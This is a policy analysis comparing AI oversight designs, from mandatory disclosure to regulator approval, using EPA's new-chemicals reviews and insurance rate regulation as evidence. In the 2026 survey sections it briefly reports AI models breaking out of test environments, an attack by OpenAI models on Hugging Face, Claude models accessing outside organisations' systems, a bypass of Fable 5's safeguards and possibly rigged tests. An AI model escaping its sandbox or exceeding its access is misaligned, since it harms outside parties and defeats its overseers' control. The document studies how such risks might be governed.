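Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes a new chemical. Until June 2016, it could start production 90 days after notifying EPA unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted. Congress then changed the law so that the company must wait for a positive decision. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* explains that the agency used to make formal decisions on about 20 percent of notices and drop the rest from review. It now has to decide on all of them, roughly five times as many.

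The change took effect immediately, so EPA had to review again, under the new rules, about 115 notices that were partway through their 90-day review (EPA, 2016). About 200 others were already on hold.

EPA (2022) told Congress that funding had stayed largely flat since the change and that it had less than half of what it needed to review new chemicals properly. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) reports that the whole toxics office had about 300 staff in 2018 and 305 in fiscal year 2022, when it needed 374. In June 2022, the new chemicals division had two human health assessors, whose work is essential to finishing a review.

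Reviews became very slow. From 2017 to 2021, EPA finished between 3 and 14 percent of its standard reviews within 90 days, and in every year more than half took over 180 days. Officially, it missed hardly any deadlines because companies voluntarily suspended the review period, though a company that refused would presumably have risked a worse decision.

The queue still held 571 cases on 1 June 2026, about the same as in April 2025, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) reports that 307 chemicals had waited more than a year. The Council represents manufacturers and wants faster approvals, but EPA's own figures show a queue of similar size.

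Money may not fully explain the review delays. In January 2025, GAO sided with manufacturers who blamed the lack of a standard review process (Borst, *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*, 2025). EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023) found that staff had never finalised 48 of the 52 division guidance documents it examined, but also that the division had too few people to write guidance while reviewing chemicals. EPA has since announced that more than 130 experts will join its chemicals office, which also handles pesticides (EPA, *Administrator Zeldin in Newsweek*). David Fischer, a former senior official there, told Bloomberg Tax that how staff conduct reviews matters more than how many staff there are (*EPA Chemicals Office Reorganization Carries Risk to Agency Goals*).

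EPA mostly avoided these delays when it reviewed new commercial microbes under the same law. According to GAO data, it finished 73 to 97 percent of those reviews on time from 2017 to 2021, when it completed only 13 to 40 a year. An AI regulator would have a similarly small caseload, though each new model might be harder to judge than a microbe.

### What the chemical change achieved

EPA now restricts far more chemicals. Of the 2,267 cases it completed between June 2016 and April 2025, it allowed 777 without restrictions and 1,001 with them. Companies withdrew 466. EPA issued orders blocking the other 23, mostly until the company did more testing, and a court later threw out nine of those orders.

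In fiscal years 2013 to 2015, by contrast, companies sent 1,883 standard notices and EPA issued 98 consent orders, which set conditions on a chemical. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* also counts 383 rules on new uses of notified chemicals in those years, so comparing orders alone exaggerates the change. In *Pace and outcomes of EPA new chemical reviews*, the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, welcomed the early rise in orders because the new law requires one whenever EPA lacks the information to evaluate a chemical.

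The Inspector General noted that none of the 3,830 chemicals reviewed by November 2022 had been barred from the market. EPA has therefore used its approval power mainly to set terms, much as a regulator would under conditional acceptance, except that companies have to wait for the terms.

These figures count decisions, and nobody seems to have measured how much illness or pollution the restrictions prevented. The costs are easier to see:

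| Yearly average | Fiscal years 2013–2015 | Fiscal years 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard notices of new chemicals | 628 | 176 |
| Notices that production had begun | 355 | 109 |

The 2016 law probably caused much of the fall, but not necessarily all of it. The number of standard notices halved in fiscal year 2019, when EPA started collecting fees under the new law. Bloomberg Law's *New Chemicals Under New TSCA*, a critical commentary, puts the drop in the share of notified chemicals reaching production at roughly 50 percent to 20 percent. Its data ran only to May 2018, so the newer chemicals had less time to reach production.

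Delay can also reduce safety. GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed* warns that delay may protect old chemicals from competition by safer new ones. The same would happen in AI if a model with better safeguards waited for approval while customers kept using its predecessor.

The backlog is also the best argument for opponents of the 2016 change. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, suggests "deemed approvals" when EPA fails to act, which would largely restore the old default (*Comments on Reforms to TSCA*). A draft bill from House Republicans would make it harder for EPA to ask for more time (Borst 2026, *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms*). Lawmakers who want an AI approval system to last should probably fund it before it takes effect.

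### Insurance prices

US states regulate car and home insurance prices in several ways, and some have switched from one to another. Under prior approval, an insurer can't charge a new price until the state accepts it. Under file-and-use, it files the price and can then start charging it, though the state may reject it later. Under use-and-file, it starts charging first and files within a few weeks.

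The names of these designs can mislead. Many prior-approval laws contain a "deemer", which treats a price as approved if the regulator doesn't respond within 30 or 60 days. Insurers in California have commonly waived the 60-day limit, because the alternative could be a rejection or a long hearing. Chemical companies suspended EPA's review deadline for much the same reason. These deadlines were meant to protect companies but gave them little protection, because the companies still needed the regulator's goodwill.

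The economist Scott Harrington compared US states over roughly the last three decades of the twentieth century and found that prior approval had little effect on average car insurance prices relative to claims. States that required approval also had more volatile prices and more drivers in last-resort pools, which cover people whom insurers turn away. After South Carolina loosened its controls in 1999 and let insurers make small price changes without approval, more insurers entered the state and its pool shrank.

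California moved the other way when voters adopted prior approval in 1988. The Consumer Federation of America, which supports the law, reported in 2013 that average spending on car insurance there fell slightly between 1989 and 2010, while it rose by more than 40 percent nationally. Safer driving and a court ruling that limited lawsuits against insurers may explain part of this. Results have been worse for home insurance. As wildfire losses grew, insurers complained that they couldn't raise prices fast enough, and several stopped selling new policies. The number of homes in California's last-resort insurance plan more than doubled between 2020 and 2024.

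Strict regulation in one state can also burden people in others. Sangmin Oh, Ishita Sen and Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva found that home insurers restricted by strict states raised prices in more lenient ones after losses in the strict states. AI developers could similarly release models first where approval is easiest. Someone could still use such a model to attack people in a country that had refused to approve it.

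The findings on delay and availability seem relevant to AI, but the findings on price are of little use for judging safety. A regulator can compare an insurance price with years of claims and order a refund if it was too high. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and a refund couldn't undo one. File-and-use therefore suits insurance much better than it would a model that can automate cyberattacks.

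### How many people each design would need

Suppose a law covers the twelve developers that have frameworks. Each year, every developer revises its framework twice and releases four major models, so the regulator receives 24 framework versions and 48 models. One official works 45 weeks a year.

Chemical reviews give a rough benchmark for staff time per file. According to the Inspector General, about 55 people in EPA's new chemicals division worked on cases in 2022. EPA completed 451 cases that fiscal year, or between five and six staff-weeks each, excluding contractors. Reviewing an innovative mine plan also took up to six staff-weeks. Six staff-weeks is therefore a reasonable guess for careful reading and questions without testing. A team of ten that tested a model for two weeks, about the length of GPT-5.6's preview, would use 20 staff-weeks. Full approval might double that, since officials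 would have to retest after each fix and write a decision that could survive an appeal.

| Design | Staff-weeks per framework version | Staff-weeks per release | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum contents | 1 | 0 | Fewer than 1 |
| Comply or explain | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Confidential filing, all read | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Endorsed code | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Reports to the AI Office | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Comment without veto | 6 | 6 | 10 |
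| Waiting period with tests | 4 | 20 | 23 |
| Conditional acceptance | 6 | 25 | 30 |
| Full approval | 12 | 40 | 49 |

The comply-or-explain and endorsed-code designs would each need an additional team to write the standard. The table leaves out adherence audits and licensed verifiers because private examiners would do most of the work. Twelve adherence audits would take about a quarter of one official's working year if each required a week of official time. Overseeing licensed verifiers would take two or three officials if eight very large developers each produced two adequacy assessments a year, and officials spent four weeks on each assessment and 15 weeks supervising each of three verifiers.

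By this estimate, full approval would take more than the entire safety unit of the EU's AI Office, which has just over 40 people and other duties. Comment would take about a quarter of the unit. California's Office of Emergency Services has no AI division and couldn't do either now. New York's new office can charge large developers for its costs, so it could probably afford ten people if it could recruit them.

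The number of releases that count as major has the biggest effect on staffing. Doubling the number of framework versions would add about six people to full approval, while doubling the number of releases would add 43. If all twelve developers released models as often as the four in GovAI's study of delayed releases, there would be about 141 releases a year, and approval would take 132 people and comment 22. If only one new flagship model per developer counted, approval would take 17 people and comment five.

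The time spent on each release matters just as much, and the 40-week figure is the least certain in the estimate. At ten weeks per release, full approval of all 48 releases would again need only 17 people. People who call approval feasible and those who call it hopeless may therefore disagree only about which models to include and how thoroughly to test them.

Yearly totals also don't show short surges in work. If four models arrive in the same fortnight, answering all of them in time would take 12 people if the agency only comments and 80 if it must give full approval. An approving agency can make developers wait, as EPA does, so it doesn't need enough staff for that peak. An agency that can only comment has to work faster or leave some files unanswered. SEC staff sent weaker letters when unexpected surges overloaded them.

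Total headcount can also be misleading. EPA had dozens of people on casework but, for a while, only two human health assessors. An AI regulator with 40 staff could have the same problem if only two of them understood biological weapons.

### Designs that work better together

Some designs cover each other's gaps. Minimum content rules give officials a document that covers every important topic and a ban on false statements, but no reason to read the document closely. A comment process gets the document read closely, and the ban makes it risky for the developer to answer comments evasively. Even with both designs in place, the developer could still give an honest, alarming answer and release the model.

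Other combinations add very little. If a state required minimum contents, an adherence audit and a confidential summary of the audit, the ten-grid developer would pass every check, because all of them measure the developer against its own framework. To add more, a combination needs at least one part in which someone outside the company judges how much risk is acceptable.

Filing with a power to halt is more promising, because officials need information to use the power well and might otherwise be unable to act on what they learn from the filings. A law could require developers to file their frameworks and test results two weeks before a major release, and require officials to comment. If the developer's answers left a severe risk unaddressed, officials could suspend the release for up to 45 days without having to prove that the developer had broken any rule. For example, an official could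 question the ten-grid threshold on day 3, get an unconvincing answer on day 10 and halt the release on day 13.

This design would need far fewer staff than full approval. If officials halted three of the 48 releases each year and spent 40 staff-weeks on each of those three, they would need about three people in addition to the ten for comment, for a total of 13 compared with 49 for approving everything. It would need fewer people because officials would not test the other 45 models, so they could miss a flaw that only testing would reveal. Verifiers could do some of that testing at the developers' expense.

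### When a power in reserve is enough

A power to halt can influence many more releases than it stops. Under the old default, a chemical company could start production if EPA said nothing, but few companies would do so when they expected an order against it. Between 1979 and June 2016, companies withdrew 2,082 notices when EPA was about to act against them, while EPA issued 1,729 consent orders. About 200 chemicals were on hold in June 2016 because EPA had found a possible risk and their makers had agreed to wait.

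This works only if the stronger power covers the problem in the complaint. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the ten-grid developer follows its framework, so the fines don't apply. Officials also have to be able to act before most of the harm happens, and a recall comes too late once a developer has published a model's weights.

The power can't be too drastic either. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that an agency whose only sanction is extreme will seldom dare to use it, and that companies will realise this. They recommended a range of sanctions, so that officials always have a slightly tougher one available. Conditional acceptance could provide such a range through staged penalties.

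Finally, the power to intervene should be part of the oversight system it supports. US officials got quick results from Anthropic by using export controls, but developers could not tell from the voluntary testing framework what would trigger those controls next time. Developers that know which risks could stop a release can address them months earlier, when it is still easy to change a threshold or repeat a test.

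## The case for and against starting with transparency

Supporters of a transparency-first policy would require developers to disclose their frameworks, test results and incidents now, learn from the disclosures, and give officials stronger powers, such as the power to halt releases, only if the evidence justifies them. California and New York have largely taken this approach, as has Illinois, apart from its audit requirement.

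### How the position developed

The idea took shape after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had disagreed about that bill, but the next month they published a joint proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They argued that without knowing what companies were building, the public couldn't sensibly decide how to regulate AI, and might pass harmful laws or fail to act when it should. They also thought that if disclosure rules turned out to be a mistake, they would do less damage than other rules would.

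California's law covers only part of what they asked for:

| Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal | California's law |
|---|---|
| Tell the public when a developer first sees a major new capability, even in an unreleased model | No public report on a model until its release |
| Publish the goals and principles that a developer trains its models to follow | No such duty |
| Publish a safety case, meaning an argument that the models won't cause a catastrophe | A framework and summaries of risk assessments |
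| Protect whistleblowers | Protection for employees who manage catastrophic risks |

No regulator would have had to approve the safety cases. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted them public so that scientists could criticise them.

In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a narrower approach in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). The largest developers would have to publish a framework and certify that they were following it, and lying about their compliance would be illegal. Anthropic presented this as an interim step while governments, companies and academics worked out safety standards, which it expected to take months or years. It hoped the disclosures would help policymakers decide whether they needed further rules.

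*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Newsom had asked for advice after the veto, takes a similar position. It combines transparency with outside risk assessment, whistleblower protection and reports of adverse events, and argues that policymakers should consider evidence beyond harms that have already happened.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, from November 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Lead author Scott Singer and his colleagues see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence in the meantime, and want California to build on the law by strengthening outside evaluation and incident reporting. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology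 that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### The argument in five premises

Taken together, these proposals suggest an argument like this:

1. Regulators don't yet know which standards to set.
2. Mandatory disclosure will teach them.
3. Someone with power will act on what they learn.
4. Stronger rules can arrive before the worst harm does.
5. Requiring approval now would do more harm than good, through delay, capture by the companies, political abuse or defeat in court.

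If nobody acts on the disclosures, or the action comes too late, a policy of starting with transparency becomes a policy of transparency alone.

### What regulators already know

Anthropic's main reason for avoiding detailed standards in 2025 was that evaluation methods become outdated within months. This is a good reason not to write a particular cyber test into a statute. But a regulator can recognise a terrible framework, such as one with a threshold of ten power grids, without a complete standard or years of disclosures.

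Governments have also learned a good deal without mandatory disclosure. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models that developers share voluntarily, and CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent through this testing.

Supporters of transparency can reply that officials without published standards will decide arbitrarily. Banks made this complaint when regulators first reviewed their living wills. Ben Lorica, a technology writer who is cautious about new AI rules, raises the same worry in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) about proposals to evaluate models before companies use them to build successors. He asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough.

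The reply is a good argument against requiring an agency to judge every framework, but it is less convincing against letting officials reject frameworks only in clear cases and with written reasons. Regulators probably know enough to reject the worst frameworks, even if they know too little to write a full rulebook.

### What disclosure has taught so far

Outsiders have learned a lot from published frameworks about what companies promise, but much less about whether the companies' tests are any good. Because developers write their own summaries, a regulator could read them for years and never learn how many developers had tested their models without ordinary hacking tools. Officials would learn more from the model reports that go to the EU's AI Office, which contain sample transcripts, but the public doesn't see those reports.

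The problems that came to light in 2026 are a useful test of what mandatory disclosure contributes:

| Problem | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|
| Possible breach of OpenAI's framework by GPT-5.3-Codex | The Midas Project compared two documents that OpenAI had published |
| OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI and outside investigators described it |
| Claude models' access to three outside organisations' systems | Anthropic reported it on 30 July |
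| A way around Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon researchers found it, and the government heard about it |

Only the Midas Project's complaint relied on the kinds of documents SB 53 requires. The attack on Hugging Face fell below the law's reporting threshold, so arguably the year's most important evidence did not come from SB 53.

The law may have helped indirectly. Its ban on false statements makes a cover-up riskier, and Cal OES may hold incident reports that aren't public yet. Legislators could also fix the gap fairly easily by widening the definition of a reportable incident.

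Until they do, the evidence will come mainly from companies willing to disclose embarrassing incidents. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. Outsiders can't tell how many more occurred at developers that disclosed nothing.

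### Whether stronger rules arrive in time

California's leaders acted on what they learned. According to Newsroom America, the November recommendations include independent testing, a shutdown power, baseline safety standards for all AI developers, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

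This is roughly how a transparency-first policy is supposed to work, although break-ins seem to have persuaded people more than required disclosures did. The timing is less reassuring, because a new law could take a year to pass and take effect. A California senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. On the same schedule, a bill introduced in January 2027 would take effect in January 2028, almost 18 months after the attack. Two thirds of the legislature could vote to make it take effect immediately, but Becerra can't count on that.

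Congress has been slower, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and may pass a bill, but it would need either the signature of a president who has dismissed calls for regulation or enough votes to override his veto.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried in his June 2026 essay *Policy on AI Exponential* that governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. Companies may be behind too. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes a growing coalition for disclosure that includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but also reports a fear that companies won't have time to prepare suitable safeguards. Disclosure can reveal that a developer is unprepared without helping it prepare.

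Until new laws are in place, governments can use older ones, as they did against OpenAI and Fable 5. But an 18-month gap is still dangerous if a developer publishes a model's weights during that time.

### The harm that approval could do

The delays at the Environmental Protection Agency are the best evidence that regulator approval can go badly wrong, but we can learn little from them about a power to halt a few releases a year.

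Regulatory capture is also a danger. Companies that need officials' approval have a strong incentive to befriend them, and large companies can spend more on doing so. Disclosure laws are vulnerable too, since California legislators weakened SB 53 after the industry lobbied them. The pool of experts is also very small. *Trust but Verify* discloses that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, is now at Anthropic, and that Ball, who was on its advisory group, is now at OpenAI. That doesn't mean either of them gave biased advice, but an agency would recruit from the same pool and lose people to the same companies whether it approved frameworks or only read disclosures.

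Opponents of approval can argue that officials could abuse it for political ends. Government action kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). If officials can do this with export controls, a licensing law might let them punish any developer they dislike.

The episode can also support the opposite conclusion, because officials stopped the models even though no approval law existed. A narrow statute could require them to give reasons and face a judge. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) lists protections of this kind, under which an agency might have to sue before restricting a model, act only on specific violations, and treat equally capable models alike. A determined government could still bend such a law, and its power to restrict models would be permanent. The case for a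 statute is therefore stronger where courts are quick and willing to rule against the government.

### The First Amendment

Courts might also strike down a US approval law under the First Amendment. Judges are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get the government's permission before they speak. An approval requirement is a prior restraint if releasing a model counts as speech.

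One of the main precedents that Mark and Scher (2025) examine on this question in *Governing AI R&D* concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project in the 1990s. US export rules required him to get a licence before sharing it. He sued, and a federal district court agreed that the requirement restrained his speech. As Mark and Scher read the appeal, the higher court declined to treat object code as speech because it instructs a machine rather than communicating with people. The case ended before the Supreme Court could settle the matter.

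They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Even if judges extended protection to a model or its output, they think courts would probably allow an approval system as an "administrative" prior restraint, a licensing procedure with safeguards for the applicant. A rule that made AI research secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to convince a court that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

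When US courts have allowed officials to review films or license other expression in advance, they have generally expected a short deadline for the decision and prompt access to a judge. An approval law that let a regulator delay developers indefinitely by not responding would therefore be easier to challenge in court than one with a fixed deadline.

Mark and Scher see a bigger obstacle in administrative law. Courts now expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims power over a major economic or political question, so an existing agency probably couldn't start licensing models on its own. Even if Congress acted, the usual rulemaking procedures might be too slow for AI. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, so his optimism about the First Amendment deserves some caution. His warning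 about slow agencies is more persuasive because it weakens the case for the policy the paper defends.

Mandatory disclosure carries legal risk too, since the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that a law requiring it to publish its views on catastrophic risk has the same flaw. Disclosure is probably still the safer choice in court, though by a smaller margin than its supporters sometimes assume.

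### Those who want more, and those who want less

A cross-party committee of British MPs rejects the idea of waiting. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. They include the lack of safety evidence before release, of mandatory incident reports and of any power to restrict or halt a model. Britain has no frontier AI law, so it could have started with disclosure, as California did, but the MPs made recommendations on all ten gaps together.

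Their best argument is that the government, which answers to Parliament, should ultimately decide which risks society accepts. They point out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. More evidence wouldn't answer this objection. Even if everyone knew exactly what the ten-grid developer's model could do, someone would still have to decide whether the risk was acceptable, and under a transparency-first policy the developer would make that decision.

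Defenders of the policy can say that elected legislators chose this arrangement and can change it. Britain also has a practical problem, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. The committee acknowledges that they are largely beyond its reach and has called for evidence on a global AI safety convention in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20.

Others think even mandatory disclosure goes too far or targets the wrong companies. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that the US can manage the dangers through voluntary testing at CAISI. Lorica would normally apply existing laws to AI within each industry. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) says that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing it in frontier models, and that developers can't do it alone. *Regulating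 AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) finds it broadly feasible for a country to regulate domestic AI use, but argues that traditional regulation works less well on development at the global frontier.

These writers are right that a hospital with well-defended computers is safer whatever any developer does. But no industry regulator supervises the criminals who buy the ten-grid developer's model. The weakness of voluntary testing is that careless developers can decline it.

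Some advocates of transparency want much more than publication. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, part of a proposal for a deal between the US and China, discusses who should see algorithmic secrets and who should have real-time access to data centres. Officials with such access could spot a rigged test while it was running, which they could not do from a published summary.

### Developers who changed their minds

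Anthropic was one of the clearest advocates of starting with disclosure and supported the California, New York and Illinois laws. By June 2026, its *Advanced AI Framework* stated that "transparency alone is not sufficient". The company now wanted mandatory outside evaluation and, eventually, some way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It offered several options and suggested governments could start with a lighter one and revisit the choice later.

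In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies had to slow improvements in what models can do so that safety work could catch up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed five principles for legislation, including evaluators embedded in the companies and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic's private lobbying looked more cautious. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained in October. The bill would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz's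 *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) replies that circulating a bill shows lawmakers what a company wants. That is a fair point, because congressional staff are more likely to copy a draft bill than an essay.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, treats the state laws as a foundation for federal ones. It proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, once it has the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. This closely resembles regulator comment without a veto, though CAISI would have some extra leverage because the proposal would also bar federal agencies from using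 unevaluated frontier models.

Both companies have moved towards stronger rules, but they still have their own interests. OpenAI wants the federal framework to override state laws on the same risks, possibly including the shutdown power California is considering. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal law were at least as strong as the toughest measures in its own proposal.

### What should trigger a stronger design

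Under a transparency-first policy, disclosure remains the only requirement if legislators do nothing, however bad the evidence looks. Legislators could change this by specifying in advance what would automatically trigger stronger powers.

None of the three state laws has one. New York's new office can write more detailed rules but can't give itself the power to stop releases. The EU came closer, since the Commission could have imposed common rules if the Code of Practice had missed its deadline. The AI Act also lets the EU's scientific panel alert the Commission to a dangerous model, though an alert only prompts officials to use powers they already have.

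A disaster would be the worst trigger for stricter rules, and a near miss would be better. If the trigger had been a model breaking out of a test and into somebody else's computers, the July attack on Hugging Face would have met it, even though nobody was hurt. But a company that reports such an incident honestly would bring stricter rules on itself. Applying the new rules to every large developer and punishing concealment heavily would reduce the temptation to hide incidents.

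Legislators could also tie the trigger to what models can do. If the law had named OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, the company's announcement about Astra on 1 September would have set off the trigger. But a trigger that relies on each developer's own thresholds would never catch the ten-grid developer, and it would give other companies a reason to raise theirs. Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal has this weakness, since a developer would announce a new capability only when its own safety plan counted it as one. Government testers should therefore decide whether a model has reached the trigger, using a published description of the capability, such as being able to automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended company.

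A fixed date is simpler. Legislators could pass a law now that gives the regulator power to suspend models, starting in, say, 18 months unless they vote to postpone it. The regulator would have time to hire people, and if legislators did nothing, the rules would end up stronger rather than weaker. The power could take effect sooner if government testers found a model with the named capability.

OpenAI's condition that the regulator first have enough staff and expertise is sensible after what happened at the Environmental Protection Agency. But if it were the only condition, a legislature that dislikes the stronger rules could delay them indefinitely by never funding the regulator.
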